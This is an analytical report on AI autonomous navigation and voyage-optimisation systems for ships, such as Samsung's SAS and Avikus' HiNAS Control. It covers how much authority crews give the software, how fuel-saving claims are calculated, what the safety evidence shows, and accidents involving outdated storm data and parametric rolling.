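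Samsung Heavy Industries' *AI Autonomous Navigation Technology Developed by SHI Successfully Crosses the Pacific* (2025) reports that SAS analysed the weather every three hours, issued 104 "optimal navigation guidance actions" and carried out 224 automatic control manoeuvres. The voyage lasted about 12 days, or roughly 100 three-hour periods, so SAS probably issued about one guidance action for each weather analysis. The manoeuvres averaged about 19 a day, or three in a typical four-hour watch. An officer could easily have approved that many changes by hand, so the workload alone didn't require the software to act without asking.

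Most of the 224 manoeuvres were probably changes of speed rather than heading. Samsung doesn't give a breakdown, but it called the voyage a demonstration of cruise-speed control and said full route optimisation was still to come. SAS can also control the engine and rudder to avoid other ships.

Samsung says SAS adjusted the ship's operation "without crew intervention", and it does not describe officers accepting guidance actions or manoeuvres at any point. PortNews (2026) repeats the counts and adds nothing about approval. Taken literally, Samsung's wording puts the manoeuvres at the "acts unless stopped" level, assuming the crew on board could take back control. But the phrase could also mean that the crew could have intervened and never needed to. On an easy crossing, a closely supervised system might run for 12 days without anyone stopping it, and that would reveal little about how it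 behaves when someone needs to stop it. A count of how often officers overrode SAS or switched it off, with their reasons, would be more useful than the count of manoeuvres.

In October 2025, the class society ClassNK issued a technology qualification for SAS-IBS, the part of the system that assesses the risk of collision or grounding, plans a safe path and manages alerts (ClassNK, 2025). The examination included a risk assessment and simulation tests. It covered this avoidance software, whereas the Pacific voyage was mainly about choosing speeds.

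A second trial with Evergreen should produce better evidence on fuel. According to MarineLink's *MoU Signed to Verify Emissions Reduction Through AI-Based Voyage Optimization* (2026), the forecasting company Weathernews will develop the baseline routes, Samsung will run the speed algorithm and control the vessel in real time, and Evergreen will supply the ship, the data and "cooperation by vessel crews". ClassNK will review the method and issue a statement on the results. The partners designed the trial to measure fuel and emissions, so it may not show what the crew approve.

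Samsung's speed control may also spread to ships that now receive only warnings. In April 2026 Samsung and Orca AI agreed to build it into Orca AI's platform. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, and each ship would still need a connection to its engine controls.

### HiNAS Control and its "Level 2" label

Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, makes HiNAS Control, which commands a ship's heading and engine RPM. Avikus' *Hyundai Intelligent Navigation Assistant System* (2025) describes the system's connections to the autopilot, engine controls and ECDIS. HiNAS Control follows the voyage plan in ECDIS and adjusts the engine for the weather, the ship's loading and the arrival time. It detects traffic by combining cameras, radar and AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity and position. It can change course and speed to avoid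 a collision.

An earlier version of the system crossed the Pacific in 2022 on the gas carrier *Prism Courage*. The Maritime Executive's *LNG Carrier Completes First Autonomous Ocean Crossing by Large Vessel* reports that the system was in use for about 5,400 nautical miles, roughly half of a voyage from Texas to South Korea, and avoided more than 100 ships.

In January 2026 the South Korean container line HMM ordered the HiNAS Control system for 40 ships, which Avikus (2026) called the largest single supply contract for autonomous navigation to date. According to the announcement carried in MarineLink's *Landmark Contract Inked on Autonomous Nav* (2026), the system "sets optimal routes and navigates without crew intervention". The Maritime Executive's *HMM and HD Hyundai's Avikus Sign Landmark Deal for Autonomous Navigation* (2026) described the technology as fully controlling the vessel's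 navigation.

Avikus says in *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance* that the crew cannot leave the bridge while its HiNAS Control system is active. A certified officer must always be there and can take manual control instantly. Avikus calls HiNAS Control a "Level 2" system, meaning that it assists the crew but leaves responsibility with them. If the weather becomes too severe for the sensors, the system alerts the crew and returns control to them, according to Avikus' *Maritime autonomous pioneer*.

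Avikus also advertises an alert three minutes before each course change. At 16 knots the ship travels 0.8 nautical miles in that time, which in open water is usually enough for an officer to check the chart and radar and stop a bad turn. If the officer does nothing, the ship turns. The software can easily give three minutes' notice of a turn in the voyage plan, because the turn's position is set in advance, but a manoeuvre to avoid a fishing boat that has just come into view may leave less time.

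### What the officers of *HMM Emerald* do

Kukmin Ilbo's *335m 거대한 실험… 바다 위 AI, 항로를 설계하다*, published in March 2026, is the best available account of how a crew uses HiNAS Control. A reporter for the South Korean newspaper boarded *HMM Emerald* in Busan before a two-week voyage to Long Beach, California. The 335-metre ship can carry 13,000 TEU and has used the system since November 2024.

Before the voyage, the second officer entered the coordinates of the departure and arrival ports to suit the schedule. HiNAS Control combined them with data on wind, waves and currents and recommended a route, shown on its screen as a curve through about 30 points across the North Pacific. It also predicted speed and fuel use for each stretch. At sea, the engine lever that officers used to move by hand now moves by itself to match the recommended speed. The crew told the newspaper that these speeds were more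 efficient than the ones the captain had planned.

In traffic, the officers decide how much to leave to the software. If they meet only two or three ships, they let HiNAS Control avoid them and watch until it has finished. When there is more traffic, the officer of the watch orders the helmsman to change course. The number of ships is a rough guide to difficulty. Two ships on crossing courses near a fishing fleet may be harder to handle than five on parallel courses, so the practice depends on an officer recognising a difficult situation before the software is partway through a manoeuvre.

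The same system therefore has different levels of authority on the same voyage:

| Decision | What happens on *HMM Emerald* | Level of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean route | The system recommends a track and follows it once it is in the approved voyage plan | Acts after approval |
| Speed | The system moves the engine lever | Acts unless stopped |
| Avoiding two or three ships | The system manoeuvres while an officer watches | Acts unless stopped |
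| Avoiding heavier traffic | An officer gives the helm orders and the system supplies warnings | Advises |

"Without crew intervention" is a fair description of the second and third rows if it means that nobody has to touch the controls for each change. It is misleading as a description of the whole voyage, because an officer sets up the route, supervises the system and takes over when they judge the traffic too heavy for it. The announcement also presented HiNAS Control as an answer to the shortage of seafarers. The system may make a watch less tiring, but an officer still has to stand every watch, so it doesn't reduce the number of officers a ship needs for watchkeeping.

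The officers have practical reasons to keep watching. The ship's three optical and three infrared cameras cover a 180-degree arc, with a maximum range of 20 nautical miles. The officers value the warnings about small fishing boats, which radar can miss. But the cameras didn't yet cover the area behind the ship, though an extension was planned, so the officers would have to find a faster ship coming up from astern by radar, AIS or eye. Ko (2026), who also reported from the ship, wrote in the Korea JoongAng Daily that HMM was still testing the system and that its operators said it can "help" plot routes and guide the ship's speed.

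### What the certificates call it

The labels on these approvals are a poor guide to what the software is allowed to do. Avikus (2025) reported that when DNV certified the design of HiNAS Control in June 2025, DNV's regional manager called the certification a step towards a notation with decision support as the mode of operation. Decision support usually means that the software advises, but on *HMM Emerald* the system moves the engine lever. The label may have applied only to collision avoidance, since Avikus listed "collision avoidance decision support" separately from voyage optimisation and track control.

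Later events fit that explanation less well. In April 2026 DNV gave HiNAS Control type approval as an autonomous navigation support system, after examining its collision avoidance, alarms, displays and control of the ship. Avikus said the product can manoeuvre by itself to avoid collisions. In a statement on fuel savings, the American class society ABS (2025) described HiNAS Control more plainly, as suggesting a route and speed and automatically controlling steering and RPM.

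Avikus has received more than 500 orders in total, and since 2023 HD Hyundai has fitted the system as standard on ships it builds. In autumn 2026, ClassNK (2026) announced a project with Avikus and the shipyard HD Hyundai Samho to assess the system for an autonomous-navigation notation on a gas carrier under construction. Many officers will therefore join ships that already have the system and will need to know which functions it controls, as well as the name on its certificate.

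### Leaving the bridge empty for part of a voyage

Avikus is also studying whether the officer could leave the bridge in quiet waters. In June 2026 it began work on a "conditional unmanned bridge" with the South Korean shipowner Polaris Shipping, ABS and Avikus's parent group. The test case, described in The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, is a 325,000-deadweight-ton ore carrier that spends much of its time in open ocean with little traffic. The ship would still have a crew, but for certain periods nobody would be on the bridge. The software would then act unsupervised and call an officer when needed.

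For now this is a study. Polaris will use the ship's operating data, including crew response times, to set the boundary between manned and unmanned periods. Avikus will set the technical requirements, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will handle changes to the ship, and ABS will assess whether the concept is safe and complies with the rules. Jaeho Kang, Avikus' co-chief executive, expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code.

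If an officer needs ten minutes to wake up, reach the bridge and understand the situation, the ore carrier will travel two nautical miles in that time at 12 knots. If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the distance between them will shrink by four miles. The system would have to recognise the problem at more than four miles, because a loaded ore carrier also needs a lot of room to turn or slow down. This should be possible with a large ship that transmits on AIS, but it is much harder with a small wooden boat that doesn't, and such boats can turn up far from land.

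The boundary therefore can't depend on position alone. The same patch of ocean may be suitable for an empty bridge on a clear afternoon but not in fog or when a sensor has failed. The software would have to detect these changes early, because nobody would be on the bridge to see them.

### Commands from the office ashore

According to Kukmin Ilbo, staff in HMM's control room on land in Busan will also be able to steer ships and adjust their speed directly once the company has installed HiNAS Control on the 40 ships. The newspaper's reporter visited the room, where large screens show each ship's position, charts, camera pictures and cargo. It was connected to 43 ships in March 2026, and HMM expected to reach 60 by the end of the year.

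Controlling a ship from shore would take more than the equipment Avikus describes in its literature. HiNAS Cloud, its product for offices ashore, provides live monitoring and recordings, and Avikus says the captain always keeps the final decision. Kukmin Ilbo reports that Maersk and other lines are understood to have already given priority control to staff ashore, but it names no source, ship or system. It may be referring to the common practice of fleet offices telling captains what speed to make. The newspaper's report is not enough evidence to conclude that people on land are steering Maersk's container ships.

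Classification societies have granted Samsung narrower approvals for remote control. ABS (2025) approved in principle a Samsung shore centre that can manage auxiliary machinery, cargo handling, and ballast and trim; the listed functions don't include steering or main-engine speed. *ClassNK issues Approval in Principle (AiP) for ‘SROC’* (India Shipping News, 2025) describes the same centre as a remote monitoring system. In 2024, DNV approved in principle a Kongsberg arrangement for moving one key role from a ship to a control centre ashore. Navigators at Kongsberg's shore bridge can also monitor several vessels at once, but Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes the bridge as serving uncrewed vessels that call for help when they need it.

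Staff ashore can already influence the engine without a remote lever, by sending a speed plan by satellite. The plan determines the engine output for as long as the crew leave HyperPilot engaged, but the officer of the watch can inspect the plan and disengage the system. A direct command from shore might come without a plan, from someone who can't feel how the ship is moving and whose connection may fail. HMM will have to decide whose command takes priority if an officer slows down for fog while staff ashore are asking for more speed.

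## How much fuel is saved, and are ships safer?

Companies sell routing software mainly on the promise of lower fuel bills. The savings they publish run from about 2% to 10%, and some simulations produce figures above 30%. Much of this spread comes from how people calculate the saving. An owner can reasonably expect to save a few percent on an ocean crossing compared with what a competent captain would have done, with more savings in a stormy winter and less in summer. The evidence on safety is much thinner. The main results are about spotting other ships, and nobody appears to have shown that ships on optimised ocean routes suffer less damage.

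### The voyage nobody sailed

A ship can't sail two routes at once through the same weather. To calculate a saving, somebody has to estimate how much fuel the ship would have burned on a voyage it never made. This estimate is the baseline, and it usually comes from a simulation. Suppose a ship burns 95 tons on an optimised crossing:

| Baseline | Fuel | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest route at constant speed, straight through a storm | 110 tons | 13.6% |
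| The captain's plan at departure, never revised | 102 tons | 6.9% |
| The route the captain would have sailed after checking each day's forecast | 98 tons | 3.1% |

The last baseline matters most to an owner deciding whether to pay for the software. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it requires guessing what the captain would have done.

ABS's *Ship Energy Performance Framework* includes a real case in which the choice of baseline greatly affects the estimated fuel saving. An owner who had hired a weather routing provider asked ABS to estimate how much fuel it had saved. ABS reconstructed the voyage from the ship's AIS positions, past weather and a model of the ship, and compared it with two alternatives that also took 430 hours. The route the ship sailed needed 726 tons of fuel, compared with 646 for the great circle (the shortest path over the globe) and 595 for the best route.

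The best route therefore saves 8% compared with the great circle and 18% compared with the actual voyage. Despite the paid advice, the ship used 12% more fuel than it would have on the great circle. It sailed about 2% farther, which explains roughly half of the excess if fuel use rises with the cube of the distance. The advice may have been poor, or the captain may have ignored it. The captain may also have avoided a storm that never arrived, whereas ABS picked the best route using weather records that nobody had during the voyage.

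In *How much can energy-efficient voyage planning save?*, Kisialiou and Halvorsen-Weare (2026) of the Norwegian institute SINTEF also used past weather. They simulated 48 weekly crossings from New Orleans to Rotterdam by the same bulk carrier, with 18 days for each. Varying the speed along the shortest path cut energy use by about 7% compared with a constant speed. Choosing the route as well saved 14.22% compared with the constant-speed voyage but 6.96% compared with the speed-optimised one, so the saving depends on whether the ship already adjusts its speed to the weather. The gain from choosing the route was 2–5% in summer and often 10–20% between October and March.

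The 7% fuel saving from changing speed alone is surprisingly large, since slowing down in unavoidable head seas saves very little. Part of the saving probably comes from giving the program perfect weather information, including when each storm will clear.

The great circle is also sometimes a route no captain would accept. In the Pacific simulations by Precioso and colleagues, ships following it met waves above the 7-metre limit on a third of departure dates. A ship leaving on 6 December 2024 would have spent 78 hours in waves above that limit, with heights of up to about 13 metres. Without sails, the optimised route burned more fuel than the great circle on 15 of the 366 dates, by as much as 28%, and many of those dates fell in the same run of December storms. Going round the storms was the right decision, but a comparison with the great circle counts the extra fuel as a loss.

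The reported saving also depends on how it is averaged. For the Atlantic crossings without sails, optimisation cut the year's total energy use by 33.6%. The average saving per voyage was 27.5%, and the median was 24%. The first figure is higher because it gives more weight to stormy voyages, on which the ship uses the most energy and can save the most. These percentages are for a small, slow ship, so they are a poor guide to the savings on a large container ship.

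### How the sellers calculate savings

Sofar Ocean's *How Wayfinder measures voyage optimization gains* says most providers measure savings by comparing the optimised route with the one the captain planned at departure. It argues that this method credits the software with changes captains would have made anyway, because they revise their plans when the forecast changes. Sofar Ocean, which sells the Wayfinder routing service, says it tested such methods and found that they can easily double the reported saving. It also quotes a person in shipping who has heard claims of 5–10% savings so often that they say, "I no longer believe any of them".

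Sofar Ocean compares each day's recommendation with the previous day's, using the latest forecast for both, and adds up the differences. It considers this conservative, but the method is biased towards showing a saving. If the program always finds the route that uses the least fuel, the difference can never be negative, so even random changes in the forecast add up to a saving. Suppose the northern route uses the least fuel under Monday's forecast, the southern route uses 5 tons less under Tuesday's, and the northern route uses 5 tons less under Wednesday's. The method records a saving of 10 tons, although the ship might have burned no more by staying on the northern route throughout.

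Sofar Ocean reports average fuel savings of 6.9% per voyage for 2025. It classes these savings as "delivered" rather than "realized", which means the figure assumes that the crew followed every recommendation. The fuel actually saved may be less.

Syroco (2026), which sells a competing program, simulates both the actual voyage and the reference voyage with the same model of the ship. Comparing a simulated reference voyage with the fuel actually burned can seriously misstate the saving. Suppose a ship burns 960 tons when it would otherwise have burned 1,000, a saving of 4%. If the model overestimates fuel by 5%, it predicts 1,050 tons for the reference voyage, and comparing this with the 960 tons on the fuel meter gives a saving of 8.6%. The model also overestimates the actual voyage, at 1,008 tons, so comparing the two simulated figures gives the correct 4%.

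DNV verified in June 2026 that Syroco's method produces consistent estimates. It did not certify any particular saving, so the average of about 10% is still Syroco's own claim. Mikael Johansson of DNV said there were no established standards for assessing these benefits, which made the provider's definition of the unsailed voyage "decisive". Bureau Veritas, another classification society, has reviewed a similar method for Blue Visby, a scheme that cuts fuel use by coordinating ships' arrival times. These reviews help a buyer compare two voyages assessed by the same company, but not one company's 7% saving with another's 10%.

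### Savings reported from ships in service

The Finnish software company NAPA reports savings of up to 7.1% in trials with the Japanese company Marubeni, on both ocean voyages and shorter ones. MarineLink's *AI at Sea* dates the trials to February 2026. The 7.1% figure is the best result, and NAPA gives no average, baseline or number of voyages. An earlier study by NAPA, ClassNK and Marubeni found a best saving of 7.3% and an average improvement of 5–6% in the ships' carbon intensity ratings, according to MarineLink's *Voyage Optimization Can Slash Emissions by 7.3%* (2023). That rating divides a ship's emissions by its capacity and the distance it sails, so a longer route can improve the rating without saving any fuel.

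NAPA's *From Suez to China* (2025) describes a 34-day voyage in which a bulk carrier operated by Lila Global took more than 167,000 tons of iron ore concentrate from the Suez Canal to Huanghua in China. NAPA sent 20 route updates, and the ship followed more than 80% of the proposals. NAPA calculated that, compared with a simulated standard route, the ship saved 35 tons of fuel, almost a day's steaming, and $40,200, or 2.5% of the voyage's total cost.

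If the ship burned 30 to 40 tons a day, the 35 tons saved is about 3% of its fuel for the voyage, or roughly one day's fuel. The saving therefore seems to come mainly from arriving a day sooner. NAPA doesn't say what speed it assumed for the standard route or how it accounted for storms, and either assumption could easily explain a one-day difference in a 34-day voyage.

HMM told Kukmin Ilbo that *HMM Emerald* had saved 2.5–4.5% of its fuel since it received HiNAS Control in November 2024. More than a year of ordinary service is better evidence than one successful crossing, and the figure comes from the ship's operator rather than the system's maker, although HMM has also ordered the system for 40 ships. The newspaper doesn't report the baseline. The crew compared the system's speeds with the ones the captain had planned, and if HMM did the same, its figure is close to what an owner needs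 to know. HD Hyundai, whose subsidiary makes the system, puts the saving at about 5% on ocean crossings.

DeepSea claims that HyperPilot saves an extra 2.8% by following a speed plan more closely, which narrows what it calls the "execution gap" between projected and actual performance. Its figures are consistent with each other. If compliance rises from 40% to 95% and savings rise in proportion, an extra 2.8% means that following the plan perfectly would save about 5%. But crews may already make the most valuable speed changes by hand, in which case automating the rest would save less.

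Results for a whole fleet are harder to interpret because owners change several things at once. Garry Noonan, director of innovation at Ardmore Shipping, writes in *Bringing AI on to the bridge* (2026) that the company installed DeepSea's onboard hardware while it was renewing hull coatings, drydocking ships and testing biofuel. The fleet's emissions fell by 14% in 2025. Ardmore attributes a saving of only 1,289 tons of carbon dioxide, or about 414 tons of fuel, to weather routing. A single 20-day ocean voyage can burn more than that, so routing can't explain much of the 14%.

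### Independent estimates and common tests

Estimates from IMO's energy efficiency programme, GreenVoyage2050, are lower than most of the sellers' figures. The *Weather Routing* entry in an older version of its information portal, developed with DNV (then called DNV GL), puts the saving at 0–5% of main-engine fuel. The potential is greatest for large ships on intercontinental voyages, but lower for large container ships and roll-on/roll-off ships because many already use weather routing. Stevens similarly argues in *Why slow steaming alone isn't enough* that more digitally advanced fleets have already made most of the easy gains.

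IMO (2026) updated the portal and an accompanying spreadsheet tool in June. *Revision of Appraisal Tool* (Kabbe, Mundal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the spreadsheet gives a low, typical and high saving for each measure. The data come from DNV's research and its work with more than 30 customers, who operate over 1,000 ships. Kabbe and colleagues warn that a particular ship's saving may fall outside the range and that the tool is for initial screening, not final decisions.

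Even a small saving can pay for the software. The older portal's stated cost was $15,000 to install and $3,000 a year. If a ship burns 5,000 tons of fuel a year at $600 a ton, a 1% saving is worth $30,000 a year. Whether the true saving is 3% or 7% therefore matters less for deciding whether to buy the software than for setting the terms of a contract that shares the savings, or for deciding whether letting the software control the engine directly is worth the risk.

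Outsiders can't easily check any of these figures. Marijan and colleagues found no standard dataset for comparing fuel models. The European Union publishes ships' fuel use, but only as annual totals, which can't show what one route saved. *WeatherRouting Bench 1.0* (2025) partly solves the problem for researchers by providing weather data, a common cost function and test problems based on real shipping routes, each with a standard route as its baseline.

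The Swedish research institute RISE organised a larger comparison, SWOPP3, in which BERS took part. RISE's *SWOPP 3 Workshop* lists 19 partners, including DNV, ABS, SINTEF and Samsung Heavy Industries. Each team used its own software with the same performance data, and reported the savings from adjusting speed alone and from adjusting both speed and route. RISE anonymised the results so that it could compare them.

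Every team used the same ship and voyages, which removes two of the main reasons why companies' figures differ. But RISE had no measurements from a real ship to check the predictions against, so the shared performance model could be wrong even if all the teams agreed on a saving of 30%. The participants met in Gothenburg on 2 June 2026 to discuss the results and plan a joint publication, which doesn't appear to have come out yet. The main public result is that BERS came close to the best entry, which suggests that the choice between good search methods matters much less than the choice of baseline.

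The ClassNK project, announced in August 2026, will use fuel records from a real ship running Samsung's SAS. Weathernews will build the baseline, so Samsung won't define the comparison for its own system. Weathernews isn't fully independent, though, because it also supplies the forecasts. The announcement carried by MarineLink mentions one ship and gives no date for results, and the partners don't appear to have published any.

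A more direct test would switch the system on or off at random for each voyage and compare the fuel used. But weather can hide a small saving. On the optimised Pacific routes that Precioso and colleagues simulated without sails, energy use had a standard deviation of about 10%. With that much variation, testers would need roughly 100 voyages with the system on and 100 with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4% saving. If a performance model could halve this variation, they would need about 25 of each. Five similar ships, each making 20 crossings a year, could complete those 50 voyages in six months.

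### What the safety results measure

High-severity close encounters fell by 52% on ships using Orca AI's camera-based lookout, according to a 2026 company study reported by MarineLink. The study covered 139 ships and more than 10.8 million nautical miles, or about 78,000 per ship, and compared the "early adaptation period" with months 10 to 12.

The ships apparently had the system in both periods, so the study compares crews who were new to it with crews who had used it for most of a year. It doesn't show how many close encounters the same ships had before installation. It also had no control group of similar ships without the system. Some of the ships may have moved to quieter waters or met less traffic in a different season. Crews may also have kept farther from other ships because they knew the office could review their encounters, which would be a real benefit but wouldn't depend on better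 detection.

A control group could change the result considerably. If close encounters fell from 100 to 48 on ships with the system and from 100 to 70 on similar ships without it, the system would have reduced them by about 31%, from 70 to 48. Orca AI could test this by fitting the cameras to a group of ships and leaving the alerts off on a random half for the first few months. Encounters in the study fell substantially as crews used the system, which is a good reason to run such a trial.

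The classification society Lloyd's Register tested how well the system detects objects and how usable the crew found it. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* reports that an assessor from Lloyd's Register was on board a small container ship as it sailed 828 nautical miles from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Malta by way of Montenegro. The route included the busy Strait of Messina and a crowded anchorage.

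Over 739 targets, the system achieved 94% precision (the share of its detections that were real objects) and 98.6% recall (the share of real objects it detected), according to MarineLink. If all 739 targets were real objects, it missed about 10 and produced about 46 false detections. That is a good result for an extra lookout, especially as the targets included small craft that radar detects poorly. The effect on safety depends on which objects it missed, since missing a fishing boat dead ahead is much more dangerous than missing a distant tanker. The result also comes from a single voyage, and even perfect detection doesn't ensure that the officer steers correctly.

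Neither Orca AI's study nor the Lloyd's Register test examined ocean routing, and a ship that detects every vessel around it can still follow a route into dangerous seas.

### Missing evidence on heavy-weather damage

Simulations suggest that an optimiser can keep a ship out of rough water if its users set a penalty for bad weather. In the Pacific tests without sails, the share of departures that met waves above 7 metres fell from 33.3% on the great circle to 1.4% on the optimised routes. But captains also avoid storms, and they do it without the perfect record of the coming weather that the program had. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty works, but it doesn't show that the program is safer than a captain.

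Safety claims about real voyages are vaguer. NAPA says the Lila Global voyage brought measurable safety benefits, but it lists results only for cost, fuel, emissions and time. On its older portal, the IMO says only that weather routing "might" reduce fatigue and weather damage.

No public dataset appears to compare accidents or heavy-weather damage on optimised and ordinary routes. Such a dataset would have to record what the software recommended, whether the captain followed it, what weather the ship met and what damage it suffered. The ships on both kinds of route would also need to be similar, because owners who buy routing software may maintain their ships better.

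The dataset would have to be large because serious damage is rare. If one ocean voyage in 1,000 ended with heavy-weather damage and optimisation halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 voyages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 voyages per ship per year, each group would need a year of records from about 2,400 ships. A large routing company might have enough voyages, but owners and their insurers hold most of the damage records.

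## How can an optimised route put a ship in danger?

An optimiser looks for the cheapest route that its data and limits allow. If the data are wrong or a limit is missing, the cheapest route it finds may be dangerous. Investigators have rarely traced an accident to a route that software chose by itself. But they have described ships whose crews relied on old storm data or wrong figures in a computer, or sailed without motion limits set, and a program with the same inputs could make the same mistakes.

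### Old storm data on *El Faro*

The US cargo ship *El Faro* sank near the Bahamas on 1 October 2015 after sailing into Hurricane Joaquin on its regular run from Jacksonville, Florida, to San Juan, Puerto Rico. All 33 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered the voyage recorder from the seabed, so investigators could compare what the captain said with the weather data he had.

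NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) describes two main sources of storm data on the ship. A satellite terminal on the bridge printed the US National Hurricane Center's advisories as text soon after their release, and the officers had to plot the coordinates by hand. The captain preferred the other source, the Bon Voyage System (BVS), a voyage optimisation program from Applied Weather Technology that drew the storm on a map.

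The storm data in BVS were usually about six hours older than the hurricane center's latest advisory. The center issued advisories at around 05:00, 11:00, 17:00 and 23:00, and the company e-mailed its files at almost the same times. Each file included only data released at least 20 to 25 minutes earlier, so it usually missed the newest advisory. On the evening of 30 September, the new advisory came out at 22:49, about ten minutes too late for the 23:00 file, which therefore carried the 16:49 advisory. The company also offered a separate update with current storm data half an hour later, but the ship hadn't requested it.

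Other delays made this worse. On the morning of 30 September, a fault caused the 05:00 file to repeat the previous file's storm data. When the captain downloaded it at 06:08, it was based on an advisory more than 13 hours old. At 06:24 he and the chief mate moved the course slightly south, agreeing that a 40-knot wind didn't justify a bigger change. One minute later, according to the NTSB's illustrated digest, *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, the satellite terminal received a forecast of 75-knot winds, with gusts to 90, within 24 hours.

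That night the captain didn't open the 23:00 file until 04:45. Meanwhile, the third mate used the latest satellite advisory to calculate that the ship would be 22 miles from the storm's centre at 04:00. He phoned the captain and suggested turning south, and at 01:20 the second mate again suggested a change. The captain kept to the planned course, apparently because he expected to be south of the storm by then. Shortly after 05:00 he compared the BVS map with an advisory that had just arrived, and said he was getting "conflicting reports" of the storm's position. Both used the hurricane center's data, but the map was almost 12 hours old, and he probably didn't realise it was so much older than the advisory.

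The old data help to explain the captain's confidence, but the NTSB concluded that the ship was receiving enough weather information to choose a safe route. The board attributed the sinking and the deaths mainly to the captain, who did too little to avoid the hurricane, relied on outdated weather data and mustered the crew too late. He chose the route himself, using the map BVS supplied. An automatic system that read only the BVS files would have had less information than he did, and no officer would have been comparing those files with the satellite advisories.

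A program can guard against this quite easily. Every storm position should include the time of the advisory it came from, and the program should calculate when the next advisory is due. If that advisory does not arrive, the program should warn the crew and stop revising the route near the storm.

Current data could still have been badly wrong. These are the errors in the hurricane center's forecasts for 08:00 on 1 October, shortly after the ship sank:

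| Forecast period | Error in Joaquin's position | Average position error, 2010–14 | Error in wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 180 nautical miles | 77 nautical miles | 60 knots |
| 36 hours | 104 nautical miles | 60 nautical miles | 35 knots |
| 24 hours | 62 nautical miles | 45 nautical miles | 30 knots |
| 12 hours | 25 nautical miles | 28 nautical miles | 5 knots |

The forecasts underestimated the wind each time. Most computer models predicted that the storm would move north-west or west, but it went south-west towards the Bahamas. Even a program that received its data without delay would therefore have planned the start of this voyage around a much weaker storm in the wrong place.

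### How slowing down can make a ship roll

Many routing programs limit the height of the waves on a route, but a ship can roll dangerously in waves well below that limit if they arrive at the wrong intervals.

A ship's stability, meaning its tendency to return upright, changes as a wave passes along the hull. When a crest is amidships, the wide upper parts of the bow and stern come partly out of the water and the ship becomes less stable. It becomes more stable as a trough reaches amidships and those parts sink back in. In parametric rolling, the ship is less stable each time it leans over and more stable each time it swings back, so every roll can go further than the last. A full roll includes one lean to each side, so the effect is strongest when two waves pass during each roll, though it can also happen with one.

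In *Revised Guidance to the Master for Avoiding Dangerous Situations in Adverse Weather* (2007), also called MSC.1/Circ.1228, IMO advises captains to avoid speeds and headings that produce this timing. The circular uses the encounter period, which is the time between one wave crest reaching the ship and the next:

T_E = 3T_W² / (3T_W + V cos α)

T_E is the encounter period and T_W is the wave period, both in seconds. V is the ship's speed in knots, and α is the angle between the ship's heading and the direction the waves come from, so it is 0° in head seas and 180° when the waves come from behind. The number 3 appears because a deep-water wave travels at about three knots for each second of its period. A 14-second wave travels at about 42 knots, and a ship heading into it at 18 knots meets it at a combined speed of 60 knots.

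In 14-second head seas, the encounter period is 588 / (42 + 18), or 9.8 seconds, at 18 knots and 588 / (42 + 12), or 10.9 seconds, at 12 knots. If the ship takes 22 seconds to complete a roll, slowing down brings the encounter period almost exactly to half the roll period, 11 seconds, which is when parametric rolling begins.

| Speed | Encounter period in head seas | Encounter period in following seas |
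|---|---|---|
| 18 knots | 9.8 seconds | 24.5 seconds |
| 15 knots | 10.3 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| 12 knots | 10.9 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

In following seas, the dangerous speed for this ship is about 15 knots, where the encounter period matches the full roll period. A captain who slows from 18 to 12 knots passes through that speed.

If fuel use per mile rises with the square of speed, slowing from 18 knots to 12 saves 56% of the fuel on that stretch. An optimiser will therefore recommend 12 knots whenever the timetable allows it, unless somebody has included the encounter period among its limits.

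The rolling limit still depends on the forecast wave period. Marjanović's tests found typical errors of 1.16 to 1.4 seconds in forecasts made a week ahead. If waves forecast at 14 seconds turn out to have a period of 15.3 seconds, the encounter period at 18 knots is 11.0 seconds, and that speed, which seemed safe a week earlier, is now the dangerous one. The program therefore has to recheck the limit with each new forecast, including on stretches where it isn't changing the route.

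### Heavy rolling in moderate waves

An ordinary delay in port can lead to this hazard, as it did for the container ship *ZIM Kingston* in October 2021, when its berth in Vancouver wasn't ready. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M21P0297*, the captain slowed to minimum speed but was still going to arrive about three days early. No anchorage was free, so he repeatedly stopped the engine off British Columbia, let the ship drift in waves of 5 to 6 metres, and then returned to the starting point.

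The first two drifts went well enough that the captain turned down an anchorage when one became available. During the third, the ship suddenly rolled as far as 36° and lost 109 containers overboard. The heavy rolling lasted about a minute and a half. With the engine stopped, V in the formula is close to zero and the encounter period nearly equals the wave period, so the crew couldn't change it by adjusting speed until they restarted the engine.

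The board had a scale model of the ship tested in a wave basin. Parametric rolling developed both when the model was drifting and when it was under way, in significant wave heights as low as 2.6 metres. A program with a 7-metre wave limit would have allowed a route through such seas without penalty. The captain made the decisions on *ZIM Kingston*, but a program that slows ships to match late berths would respond similarly to the same delay.

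The Transportation Safety Board of Canada criticises IMO's circular for treating parametric rolling as a heavy-weather problem and offering little practical guidance, and notes that IMO hadn't updated it in more than 17 years. The formula gives the timing of the waves, but it doesn't show whether they are high enough, or the hull the right shape, to cause large rolls. An optimiser that rejected every matching period would therefore avoid many harmless combinations of speed and heading. A model of the particular hull would do better, although IMO advises treating such software only as a "supporting tool", according to the UK coastguard agency's copy of the circular, MCA's *Navigation Safety*.

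Experts suspect parametric rolling in several other recent losses. ClassNK (2023) mentions a series of cargo collapses on large container ships and car carriers, including one in which more than 2,000 containers were lost or damaged.

### *CMA CGM G. Washington*: the advice was followed and containers still fell

In January 2018 the container ship *CMA CGM G. Washington* was crossing from Xiamen in China to Los Angeles, advised by a routing service called RouteGuard. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reports in *Loss of 137 containers from the container ship CMA CGM G. Washington* (2020) that the service recommended a track about 120 nautical miles further south to avoid waves of more than 6 metres. The captain adopted the new track immediately.

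The ship was on this amended track on 20 January when it rolled 20° to one side and then 20° to the other. It lost 137 containers overboard, and another 85 were damaged. MAIB concluded that parametric rolling almost certainly caused the large rolls.

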